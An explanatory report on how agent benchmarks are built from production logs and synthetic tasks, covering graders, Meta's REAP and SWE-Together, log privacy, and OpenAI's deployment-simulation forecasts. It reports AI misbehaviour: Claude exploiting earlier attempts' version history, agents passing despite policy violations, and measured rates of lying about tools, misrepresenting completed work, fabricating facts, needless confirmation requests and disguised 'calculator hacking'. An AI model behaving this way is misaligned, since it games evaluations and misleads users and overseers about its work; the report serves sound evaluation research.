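# Building Agent Benchmarks from Production Logs and from Synthetic Tasks: Realism, Label Quality and Dependency Depth

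## What an agent benchmark task contains and where tasks come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. An agent benchmark measures agents, which are language models that act by repeatedly calling outside software and reading the results. Companies use agents to fix bugs, change hotel bookings and process refunds, and anyone about to rely on one wants to know how often it will get the job right. A benchmark score can help estimate this only if the tasks resemble the job and the scoring is sound. Both depend on whether the tasks came from records of real use, experts or language models.

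An ordinary chatbot takes in text and returns text. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, treat the environment as the most basic difference: a chatbot only converses, while an agent can also change things such as files and databases. It does this through tools. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, for instance a database search or a command that sends an email. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments. Software around the model runs the function and passes the result back, and the model then makes another call or stops. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single step as

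$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

Running tool $d$ with arguments $u$ in state $s$ returns feedback $f$ and leaves the world in state $s'$. A refund changes the state, while a search normally leaves it as it was.

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one session, and a production log is a store of traces from a deployed agent that real people use. Traces can be long. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding-agent sessions on the code-hosting site GitHub, contains 28,487,431 tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session with a non-empty log. Most of these calls are routine file operations, such as viewing, editing and searching (39.9%), or shell commands (37.4%).

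### A refund in five calls

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund. The agent needs five calls to handle the request properly.

| Call | What it does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the customer | Nothing |
| B | Lists the customer's orders | A |
| C | Fetches the refund policy | Nothing |
| D | Issues the refund | B and C |
| E | Emails the customer | D |

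The last column gives the task's dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one call needs another's output or effect:

```
A --> B --+
          +--> D --> E
C --------+
```

*PowerDAG* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing electricity grids, gives the rule that a call runs only after every call that leads to it, and that two calls with no path between them can run in either order. In this graph, C has no path to or from A or B, so it can come first, second or third. The three correct orderings are therefore C-A-B-D-E, A-C-B-D-E and A-B-C-D-E.

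Dependency depth is the number of calls on the longest chain. The refund has five calls, and its longest chain is A, B, D, E, so its depth is four. An agent that can issue several calls at once could run A and C together and finish in four rounds, but no fewer. The gap between calls and depth can be much wider. An agent that reads forty unrelated files makes forty calls at a depth of one. Some researchers, including Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, count the arrows on the chain instead of the calls, which gives the refund a depth of three.

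The arrows into D represent different kinds of dependency, and the difference matters for grading. The agent can't issue the refund without the order number from B, but the refund tool may still run without C, and the shop may then pay out money it doesn't owe. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes both situations in its simulated shop and airline. A payment method missing from the customer's profile triggers an error, but the baggage allowance appears only in the written policy, so the agent has to apply it without any prompting from the software.

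### The parts of a task

A task has a request, an environment, a label and a grader. In the refund task, the request is the customer's message. The environment consists of the shop's records and policy, plus the tools that read and change them. The label is the correct outcome, such as one refund of the right amount on the right order, one email, and no other change. The grader is the procedure that compares the agent's run with the label.

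Notation varies more than content does. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define a task in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on business work, as

$$x = (b_0, g, T, U, C)$$

Here $b_0$ is the initial state of the database, $g$ the user's goal, $T$ the set of tools, $U$ a simulated user and $C$ a set of hidden checks. A language model plays the user and gives facts such as a booking reference only when the agent asks for them. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from real sessions. Each contains an instruction, a cleaned starting workspace, a verification program and metadata for sorting.

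Both definitions include the label in the grader, because a program that checks for the answer has the answer written into it. Distinguishing the two still helps when a score looks wrong, because the label can name the wrong order, or the grader can reject good work even though the label is correct. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a grader that expected 96.124991… and penalised 96.12.

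The environment also has to return to the same starting point before every attempt. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the version history from earlier attempts. ThinkingBox avoids this by starting fresh tool processes from the same initial records for each attempt, as Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains.

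### Four graders

A grader that matches reference calls compares the agent's calls with the expected ones. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), compares the parsed structure of calls, a method that scales to thousands of functions. One of its items, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, is about the odds of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 throws of a loaded die. Its label is a single call, `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. Matching works well for one call, but for the refund, a grader that accepted only A-B-C-D-E would fail two of the three correct orderings. Microsoft rejects fixed sequences because an agent might skip a redundant lookup or retry a read after an error and still finish the job.

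**Checking the final state.** This grader inspects the database after the run and ignores the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues annotate each task with the database changes a correct agent would make, then compare the resulting database with the one the agent left. They also search the agent's messages for required information, such as an amount of money. Each check gives a 0 or 1, and the two are multiplied, so a run must pass both. This method works only if each request has one correct outcome. To find ambiguous requests, the team ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

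An agent can reach the correct final state despite performing poorly along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could violate policy by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Similarly, an agent that never fetches the policy in the refund task will pass whenever the customer is eligible. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation.

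Coding benchmarks usually grade by **running tests**. In each *SWE-bench* task (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), at least one test fails on the original code and passes after the human developer's fix. The agent's patch must also make that test pass, while further tests (a median of 51) check that older features still work. The patch need not resemble the developer's. Running tests is not sharply distinct from checking state. ThinkingBox's state checks, for example, are short Python tests that run over database records.

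**Applying a rubric with an LLM judge.** Some requirements can't be checked in a database, such as whether a refund email explains the decision clearly. Builders write these requirements into a rubric, which a second language model, the LLM judge, applies. Anthropic's example, also a refund, has rubric lines on empathy, clear explanation and whether the reply is based on the policy the agent fetched. In a Microsoft task about a quiet hotel room, the judge checks only whether the reply presents the preference as subject to availability, and a state check covers the rest. LLM judges make mistakes, so builders compare their verdicts with human ones, for instance using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

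A task can have several graders. Anthropic's refund example combines the rubric with a state check, a list of required calls and a limit of ten turns.

### Where tasks come from

Production logs contain requests that users actually made, so benchmark builders don't have to invent them. Lv and colleagues started with 110,170 sessions in which developers used an agent called OpenClaw to inspect code, edit files and run commands, and ended up with 281 tasks. A raw session isn't yet a task because it may contain private information, depend on files that existed only on the user's machine, state the goal incompletely, or offer no clear criterion of success. A team that hasn't launched its agent has no production logs to use.

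Experts can write tasks before launch and decide what the right answers are. By Anthropic's standard, two domain experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a run. Its engineers advise teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures from the bug tracker and support queue. Writing tasks carefully is slow, which keeps such benchmarks small. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose quality over quantity and released 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

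Language models and programs can produce tasks in bulk before a product launches and without exposing users' private data. Maekawa and colleagues give two more reasons to generate tasks. Published questions can leak into training data or turn up in a web search during the test, while tasks generated at evaluation time can't have leaked. A generator also lets the builder set the number of calls, the depth and the number of irrelevant tools separately, which isn't possible with real requests.

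In practice, a single task often combines sources. Yao's team designed the databases and policies by hand, used GPT-4 to write code that filled the databases, and then wrote and checked the requests by hand. Lv's team took its requests from users but rewrote them as standalone instructions and rebuilt the workspace around them. A synthetic task is one whose request, environment or label came from a language model or a program. Many benchmarks that look handmade are partly synthetic by that definition, so it's more informative to ask about the request, environment and label separately.

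Many teams with deployed agents have no benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of its case-study teams relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real traffic. Of the five teams that built their own benchmarks, one started from scratch with expert labels and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

### What builders trade

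Three qualities decide what a benchmark is good for, and builders rarely get all of them.

Realism is how closely the tasks match a named real use in wording, mix, context and environment. Builders need to name the use because real uses differ so much. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) draws on 4,782 sessions of software engineers working in JetBrains programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known coding benchmark, but well under half of the user messages in the sessions that had at least three. The other messages include requests to explain code, plan, review and answer questions. The paper concludes that no coding benchmark is realistic for everyone and that builders should state the use they have in mind.

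Label quality is how reliably the label separates correct runs from incorrect ones. Dependency depth matters because a benchmark full of shallow tasks provides little evidence of how well an agent handles work where each step depends on the one before.

Maekawa's generated tasks use functions with random names like `func_yep` that pass three-digit integers to one another. The builder knows the right answer exactly and can set the depth at will, but the tasks are unlike anything customers ask for. *K-Bench* (2026), at the other extreme, is a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents. It keeps the original mix of requests because it doesn't require reconstructed environments or verifying programs, but LLM judges must do all the scoring. Lv and colleagues drop any request whose outcome a program can't verify, including everything that calls for aesthetic judgment. This makes their labels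 more reliable but excludes part of real demand.

Dependency depth is the hardest of the three to determine from published figures, because most builders report length instead. ThinkingBox's five business domains average between 4.4 and 8.8 actions per task, compared with 45.6 calls per session in *AgentLogs*. These figures cover different kinds of work, and readers cannot infer the length of the dependency chains from either one.

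### A short history

Language models wrote much of the first wave of tool benchmarks. *ToolLLM* (2023) covers more than 16,000 web services, and its construction "purely uses ChatGPT" with minimal human supervision. *API-BLEND* (2024) describes ToolAlpaca, for which ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 produced 3,938 examples in a simulated environment, and API-Bank, which has 314 dialogues and 753 calls. Hosting so many real services was expensive and unreliable. According to *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), five of nine such benchmarks didn't support running the tools. A grader can't inspect the final state of a task on those benchmarks because there is no working environment.

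Coding benchmarks then took their tasks from work that people had already done. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after each fix, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By early 2026, leading models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a version with more reliable tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other benchmarks derived from SWE-bench that add programming languages, images and longer jobs. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar shift in web benchmarks, from toy pages to replicas of real sites and then to the live web.

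However, GitHub issues are written to other developers, and people talk to agents differently. *K-Bench* traces the use of deployment traffic to two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each with around a million chatbot conversations. WildBench picked 1,024 hard tasks from such logs, but it graded single replies. By late 2025 some companies were privately building agent benchmarks from their own logs, and published ones followed in 2026. *REAP* (2026) describes a pipeline that creates tasks from production use of a coding agent inside one company's code repository. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of those tasks. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of Lv's OpenClaw tasks.

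*TraceDance* (2026) automates more of the process. A user describes a behaviour to test, such as what an agent does after receiving an error message with instructions for fixing the next call. The system searches deployment traces for matching moments and cuts the recording there. The model under test then chooses the next action, and LLM judges score it against a rubric. One item tests a single step using 17 recorded messages and 60 tool definitions, or about 42,000 tokens of input.

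## Turning production sessions into executable tasks

A raw coding session lacks a working environment and a label, but the project's version history can help supply both. Meta's REAP (Relevance and Execution-Audited Pipeline) uses that history to turn developers' sessions with a coding assistant into a benchmark called Harvest, without manual labeling.

Meta wanted a quick way to tell whether a new model or a new set of tools would help its developers. An A/B test takes weeks and gives some real users the worse version. In a shadow deployment, a new agent runs alongside the live one without affecting users, but the results differ from run to run. Public benchmarks are fast and repeatable, but they don't match Meta's programming languages, its code structure or the way its developers write prompts. Most Harvest tasks are in Hack, a language Meta created for its own servers.

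### From a prompt to a failing test

Suppose that in March a developer asked the assistant to make a date parser accept two-digit years and merged the resulting change the same day. REAP would turn this session into a task as follows.

1. It links the prompt to the one merged code change that came out of it, here the edit to the parser.
2. It takes today's codebase and applies the reverse of that change. The parser rejects two-digit years again, while the rest of the code stays current.
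3. It retrieves existing tests that might exercise the changed code.
4. A language model reads the prompt and drops it if it gives the solution away or asks for something that no test can check.
5. A second model-based check looks at each test and keeps those that are relevant to the change.
6. The pipeline runs the remaining tests several times. A test stays only if it reliably fails on the reverted code and passes once the change is back. Warm-up runs come first, so that a temporary infrastructure fault doesn't count as a failure.

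The agent under test gets the developer's prompt word for word, along with the reverted codebase. It solves the task if its edit makes the failing tests pass.

The reversal can reveal the answer, because some coding tools display the local changes in a workspace and the most recent one in a Harvest task is the reversal. An agent that looked at it would see the answer with plus and minus signs swapped. The environment also lacks any unfinished edits the developer had open in March, which the prompt may have been about. Meta plans to restore these edits from recorded snapshots of the workspace.

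### Why Meta reverts changes on current code

SWE-bench tests the agent on an old version of a project. This is feasible for a Python package whose dependencies fit in a container. Meta's code, however, is in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many teams and products. Version control still has the old files, but building and testing them also requires the build infrastructure from that time, which no longer exists.

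The same decay affects Harvest after its release. Later commits can rewrite the code around a reverted change or break the tests that grade it, so Meta has to keep regenerating the benchmark against the current codebase. The filters are automatic because people couldn't check every task at that pace. Frequent rebuilding means new tasks can postdate a model's training data, but also that scores from different editions aren't comparable. Four models had solve rates between 53.2% and 72.2% on an earlier version, but the tasks, the filters and the models have all changed since.

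Simply undoing an old change often fails. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Change2Task*, tried it on 621 bug fixes from public benchmarks, and plain reversal produced a valid task for only 81 of them (13.0%). The usual obstacle is that someone has since edited the same lines. An existing method called PR Mirror, which asks a language model to undo the change, recovered 62.3%. The Microsoft team's own method recovered 80.5% by escalating:

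- It tries plain reversal.
- If that fails, it searches the current file for the block of code that the fix introduced, and swaps in the old block if it finds exactly one match.
- If that fails too, a coding agent gets up to four attempts to recreate the fault, with feedback after each.

Recent changes should be easier to undo than these because less of the surrounding code has changed since, so 13% is probably too pessimistic for a pipeline like REAP.

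A recreated task might still be easier or harder than the original. Qi and colleagues tested this with 900 pairs, each made of an original benchmark task and its reconstruction on newer code. Four agents attempted both versions, which gave 3,600 comparisons. The agents solved 41.1% of each set, and in 89.7% of comparisons the agent got the same result on both versions. In the rest, it solved only the original 186 times and only the reconstruction 186 times. Some of these differences arise because an agent doesn't always get the same result when it repeats a task. This is good evidence that undoing a change preserves difficulty on average, at least for changes that survive the checks.

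However, the agent, not the simpler methods, built 615 of the 900 reconstructions. The faults in those tasks correspond to real ones, but a language model wrote the code that contains them, so the environments are partly synthetic. Sharing one working environment among several tasks cut setup time by 58%, but spending on models and automation roughly doubled, so the total bill fell only from $1,917 to $1,710.

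Frozen environments still need maintenance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports how pass rates changed when maintainers repaired some of the command-line tasks in *Terminal-Bench*, a public benchmark. The pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% on one task and from 5.0% to 80.0% on another. On a third, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the grader had been accepting wrong outputs before the repair, after a broken build left it without the correct answer.

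Builders also replace tasks because people start using agents differently. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, draws its internal CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task in the third version was more than twice as large as in the first. The first version covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing, and later updates added planning, code review and questions about the codebase. For version 4.0, Cursor added long tasks such as investigations and managing running jobs.

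### How well the filters match human judgement

REAP relies on language models to judge whether a prompt is testable and whether a test is relevant. The team compared both judgements with the consensus of human annotators, and measured how often the annotators agreed with each other before they discussed the difficult cases.

| Judgement | Model and human consensus | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|
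| Is the prompt testable? | 87% (kappa 0.74) | 85% (kappa 0.70) |
| Is the test relevant? | 86% | 70% |

The formula for Cohen's kappa uses the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both kappas in the table imply a $p_e$ of about 0.5, the rate at which two labellers would agree if each called half the prompts testable at random. The classifier's kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.74.

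The two columns measure different things, so the higher numbers in the middle column don't show that the models outperform the annotators. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, the consensus must side with one of them. If they also keep every label they already agreed on, the average annotator matches the consensus on all the agreed cases and half the disputed ones, which is 92.5% for testability (85 + 15/2) and 85% for relevance (70 + 30/2). On this calculation, the classifier is somewhat worse than an average annotator at spotting testable prompts and about as good at judging tests.

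The 70% is the more worrying number, because it means experienced engineers often disagree about which tests are relevant. In an earlier, smaller check, two of the paper's authors labelled 30 prompts and 15 pairs of changes and tests. Two cases show why these judgements are difficult. In one prompt, a developer reported a possible bug after a recent change but didn't ask for a fix. The classifier called it a bug-fixing task, but the annotators decided the developer was only investigating. In the other case, the model rejected a generic test as unrelated, although the developer who wrote the change had listed it in the test plan.

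Wrongly rejecting a good test makes the benchmark smaller, while wrongly accepting a bad one could corrupt a label. The repeated runs offer some protection, because a test unrelated to the changed code shouldn't switch from failing to passing when the change is reapplied. They can't catch a test that is related to the change but checks something the prompt never mentioned. Developers often merge more than they asked the agent for, and a good solution to the prompt would fail a test that checks the extra work.

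### What is left, and what the scores mean

REAP filtered tens of thousands of candidate changes down to 132 tasks, but only 108 remained when it applied the filters in a different order. Some filters must depend on the output of earlier ones or give different results on different runs, because filters that gave each task a fixed yes or no would leave the same tasks in any order. So two companies could follow the same written procedure and get noticeably different benchmarks.

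The five models tested on Harvest scored between 42.9% and 58.2%. The top three differed by no more than the variation between repeated runs, so Harvest doesn't show which of them is best. It also has only 132 tasks. If these are treated as a random sample of similar work, a solve rate near 58% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Comparing models on the same tasks narrows the margin for the difference between them, but a gap of two or three points would still be weak evidence that one is better.

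The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools. Meta compared a basic harness with one closer to a full programming environment, which had better navigation and could check edits automatically. Models solved more tasks with the fuller harness, and the differences between models shrank. File searches made up 48.5% of GPT 5.1 Codex's tool calls with the basic harness and 11.6% with the fuller one. Files explaining the company's coding conventions helped most when the harness was weak. For a company choosing what to deploy, this is evidence that better tools may matter as much as a better model.

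### What each filter removes

Every requirement in the pipeline has a sensible purpose, and every one also removes a particular kind of work.

| Requirement | Work that drops out |
|---|---|
| One prompt leads to one merged change | Long debugging conversations, questions, planning, and work that the developer rejected or abandoned |
| The change can be undone today | Edits to code that others have since rewritten |
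| The prompt is testable and doesn't reveal the solution | Documentation, purely visual changes, open-ended investigations, vague requests, and prompts that contain the fix |
| A relevant test exists | Much dead-code removal and some new features |
| The test gives a stable result | Work covered only by tests that pass and fail unpredictably |

Leaving out multi-turn sessions removes much of what makes an agent's job difficult. A developer may need six messages to get a bug fixed because the first explanation was poor, the agent misunderstood, or the bug was hard to find. Harvest contains only requests that one prompt could convey. It would also exclude the many messages in the JetBrains sessions that asked for explanations, plans or reviews.

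Dropping rejected work also biases the benchmark towards problems that an agent has already solved, because a session enters Harvest only if it ended in code that a developer was willing to merge. In about 65% of the changes that the earlier version retained, AI had written every character. A new model that solves such a task is partly reproducing what another model, perhaps from the same family, did before. The benchmark also omits requests on which the old assistant failed completely, although a company considering an upgrade would probably care about those most.

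Requiring that a change can be undone skews the selection of tasks towards code that few developers edit, because undoing changes in heavily edited code produces conflicts. Heavily edited code is also where an agent is most likely to run into other people's assumptions. The skew is smaller when a pipeline uses recent changes than when it includes changes up to a year old.

REAP measures part of the distortion that comes from relying on tests. Its relevance filter keeps only about 60% of dead-code removal tasks and about 84% of feature requests. A deletion rarely comes with a test that fails beforehand, because the program usually works the same with or without the unused code. If the two kinds of task were equally common before the filter, dead-code removal would make up only 42% of them afterward. A builder can correct for this by giving the surviving dead-code tasks more weight. Weighting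 can't restore documentation or multi-turn debugging, because no such tasks remain.

The team fairly describes Harvest as a trustworthy sample of testable work, which is probably cleaner and better specified than the traffic it came from. A model that solves 58% of Harvest may well solve a smaller share of everything developers ask for. The ranking of models could even change if one handles vague requests better than another.

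### SWE-Together keeps the conversation

A different team at Meta tried to keep the kind of multi-turn sessions that REAP discards. For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 coding sessions that developers had donated or published, and turned 109 of them into tasks.

Simple rules first keep only sessions with several real user messages, code edits and an identifiable public repository. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses these rules, gives two of the thresholds: the repository must have at least 10 GitHub stars, and the agent must have written at least 30% of the code. A language model then reads a summary of each session and rejects the session if its main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a live service, private credentials or a deployment. Finally, an agent in an isolated container downloads the project at a fixed old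 version, finds out how to build it, and writes tests and instructions for a simulated user. The agent can go back to the old version because the projects are public and relatively self-contained.

The original user's later messages can't be replayed to a new agent because they respond to what the original agent did. For example, "No, the other config file" makes no sense to an agent that picked the right file immediately. SWE-Together therefore uses a simulated user, which receives the original user's goals and a description of what prompted each message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user stays silent by default, but it can choose to ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or request an outside check.

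The simulated users are hard to tell apart from real ones. Four annotators saw pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulator, and had to choose the real one. They picked the simulator in 46% of 312 judgements, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, across seven tested models, the simulator expressed only 71% to 74% of the original requests, weighted by importance. Some omissions are appropriate, because an agent may do something before the user has to ask. In other cases, the agent may have lost marks for failing to meet a requirement the simulator never mentioned.

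For grading, Wu and colleagues use an LLM judge with a fixed rubric for each task, supported by tests. They found tests alone unreliable, since a narrow test may accept only one way of writing the code, while a broad one may check for features that nobody requested. A run passes if it earns at least 0.85 of the available points. Grading the original solutions is a useful check on the rubric, and only 73 of the 93 that could be extracted (78%) passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining the change to the user or finding the cause before editing, which a final patch cannot show. Other patches lacked work that had continued in another session, and a few human solutions really were incomplete.

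The seven models passed between 40% and 63% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, although it passed both of its two attempts on only 52% of tasks. Models with higher pass rates also tended to need less correction. The researchers counted each explicit correction as 1 and each hint of doubt as 0.2, which gave an average of 1.38 per session for Opus 4.8 and 2.17 for the weakest model. This count had a correlation of −0.92 with the pass rate. The design partly explains the correlation, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the simulator more to correct. The count is still useful because two agents can reach the same final code after very different amounts of correction.

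### How many sessions a benchmark needs

Both Meta pipelines discard about 99% of their starting material or more. Other benchmarks vary widely.

| Benchmark | Starting material | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Tens of thousands of merged changes | 132 | Under 1% |
| SWE-Together | 11,260 sessions | 109 | 0.97% |
| RealClawBench | 110,170 sessions | 281 | 0.26% |
| SWE-bench | About 90,000 pull requests | 2,294 | 2.5% |
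| Change2Task | 1,783 records from existing benchmarks | 900 | 50% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Change2Task keeps half of its material because other researchers had already filtered it and because a pull request is much closer to a finished task than a conversation is. Harvest counts only sessions that led to a merged change, so its share of all conversations must be even lower.

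At SWE-Together's rate of about 1%, a team that wants 100 tasks needs roughly 10,000 sessions. The rate was similar across its four collections, from 0.8% for the largest to 1.3% for a set of community donations, with traces from a payments company's production code at 1.1%. A small company with a few hundred sessions could expect a handful of tasks, and would do better to write some by hand or relax its requirements.

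Usable sessions are scarce, so researchers reuse them. *SWE-WhatIf* has 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from a newer release of one of its sources. It limits the new sessions to eight per repository so that no single project dominates. Because most of its sessions come from SWE-Together, good results on both benchmarks are weaker confirmation than good results on two independent benchmarks would be.

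*UserSWE* (2026) avoids the low yield by taking only statistics from its logs. It measures how developers open a conversation and what kind of message tends to follow another in 20,859 sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. These statistics guide a simulated user, while the 72 tasks come from repository history and existing benchmarks. The conversations therefore follow realistic patterns, but no task reproduces a real session. The paper acknowledges that the statistics leave out how users phrase requests and which types of task they bring.

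### Consent and private content

Benchmark builders need permission to use the logs before they can do any of this filtering. SWE-Together uses sessions that people chose to release, which provides permission but makes the benchmark depend on who volunteers. Developers who publish their sessions may work on different things from those who don't, and they are unlikely to include bank employees.

Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions, which lets it include work on a large private codebase. The median prompt has 390 characters, and the median reference solution changes 181 lines. In the public benchmarks Cursor used for comparison, median prompts ranged from 1,185 to 3,055 characters and median solutions from 7 to 10 changed lines. One CursorBench task consists of a short complaint about a retry error and a request to check the logs, and the cause is a fault in a build tool.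 The requests are real, but they come from people who build coding agents and probably know better than most what they can leave out of a prompt.

Private material can still end up in a model's training data. Cursor said in March 2026 that using internal sessions avoided training-data contamination entirely. It later disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5. Cursor says this gives the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, and that it has removed the data for future models.

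Logs from customers raise harder problems than logs from employees because they can contain names, addresses, passwords and other companies' code. De-identification replaces or deletes such details, and in an executable task it must do so consistently. In the refund request from the start of this report, if a builder changes the customer's name in the message but not in the shop's database, the first lookup finds nothing and the task becomes impossible. If the order number changes in the database but not in the label, the grader rejects a correct refund. Replacing every detail with a tidy placeholder can also make the task easier, since real records contain misspelled names and customers who share an address.

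A builder can go further and remove the content. AgentX, a benchmark for the speed of servers that run language models, does this with 393 sessions recorded from people who opted in. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a process that deletes all prompts, source code, tool arguments and tool results. It divides each input into blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments) and replaces each block with a hash, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. Each hash also depends on the blocks before it, so two requests in the same session that begin with the same 6,400 tokens share their first 100 hashes. This matters for speed because a server can reuse its earlier computation for text it has already processed.

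To run the benchmark, software fills the blocks with artificial code and tool output, and reproduces the original timing and the branches where an agent started helpers in parallel. This preserves features of real use that an invented workload could easily miss. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and 44% of sessions involve helper agents. But the sessions no longer contain a request for a model to fulfil, and SemiAnalysis states that the data can't be used to evaluate the quality of a model's work.

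## Continuing recorded conversations with a different model

Most sessions never become executable tasks, because builders can't rebuild the environment or find a test that fits. Builders can use a log more simply by keeping a recorded conversation up to some point, deleting the rest, and having the model under test write the next turn. In the refund example, a builder could cut the log just after the agent listed the customer's orders. The new model would see the same messages and tool results as the old one and choose what to do next. The builder wouldn't need a copy of the shop's database to reach that point, because the results of the earlier calls are in the log.

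The prefix is the part of a recorded conversation that researchers keep. How they choose prefixes largely determines what the scores mean. OpenAI samples prefixes at random to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, while ByteDance's TraceDance picks moments when a deployed model went wrong.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for predicting how model X would behave in place of model Y, which the company has already deployed.

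1. The team samples user messages uniformly from Y's recent conversations and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. Model X writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An LLM judge with a fixed prompt checks the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
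5. After X's release, the same judges grade X's real conversations, and the team compares the two rates.

In the paper's notation, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the share of X's responses to Y's prefixes that show misbehaviour $c$. It estimates $r_c(X)$, the rate once X is in use. The estimate works only because the sampling is uniform, so common requests appear in the sample about as often as users make them.

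The judges look for faults, such as an invented tool result, and don't need a reference solution. The method can therefore cover requests with no single right answer, which REAP has to discard. But a low rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that the model did what users asked.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of a response, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, file attachments and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chat better than agent work.

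### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a release, a company mainly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

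Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the older tests 7. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, where the prompts showed no difference between models and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the older tests 7. The simulation is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

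The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

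Reusing the old rates turned out to be hard to beat. The team had registered its statistical test in advance. If the judge flags $K$ of $N$ real responses, a forecast $p$ receives the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly when it gives the observed count a very low probability. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). A few of the 20 kinds show why the average is so sensitive.

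| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which couldn't have been predicted from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. If it had just matched the old rate on fabricated facts, its average would have been better than the old rate's.

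The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast predicted a large drop, but the actual rate tripled and was 21 times higher than predicted. An audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The method can therefore reveal a new problem but still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be in a later model.

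The simulation forecast the new rate of misbehaviour better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it was more stable. This makes sense, since no forecast can improve much on the old rate when little has changed. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't limit their use of the simulation to the cases where it will help.

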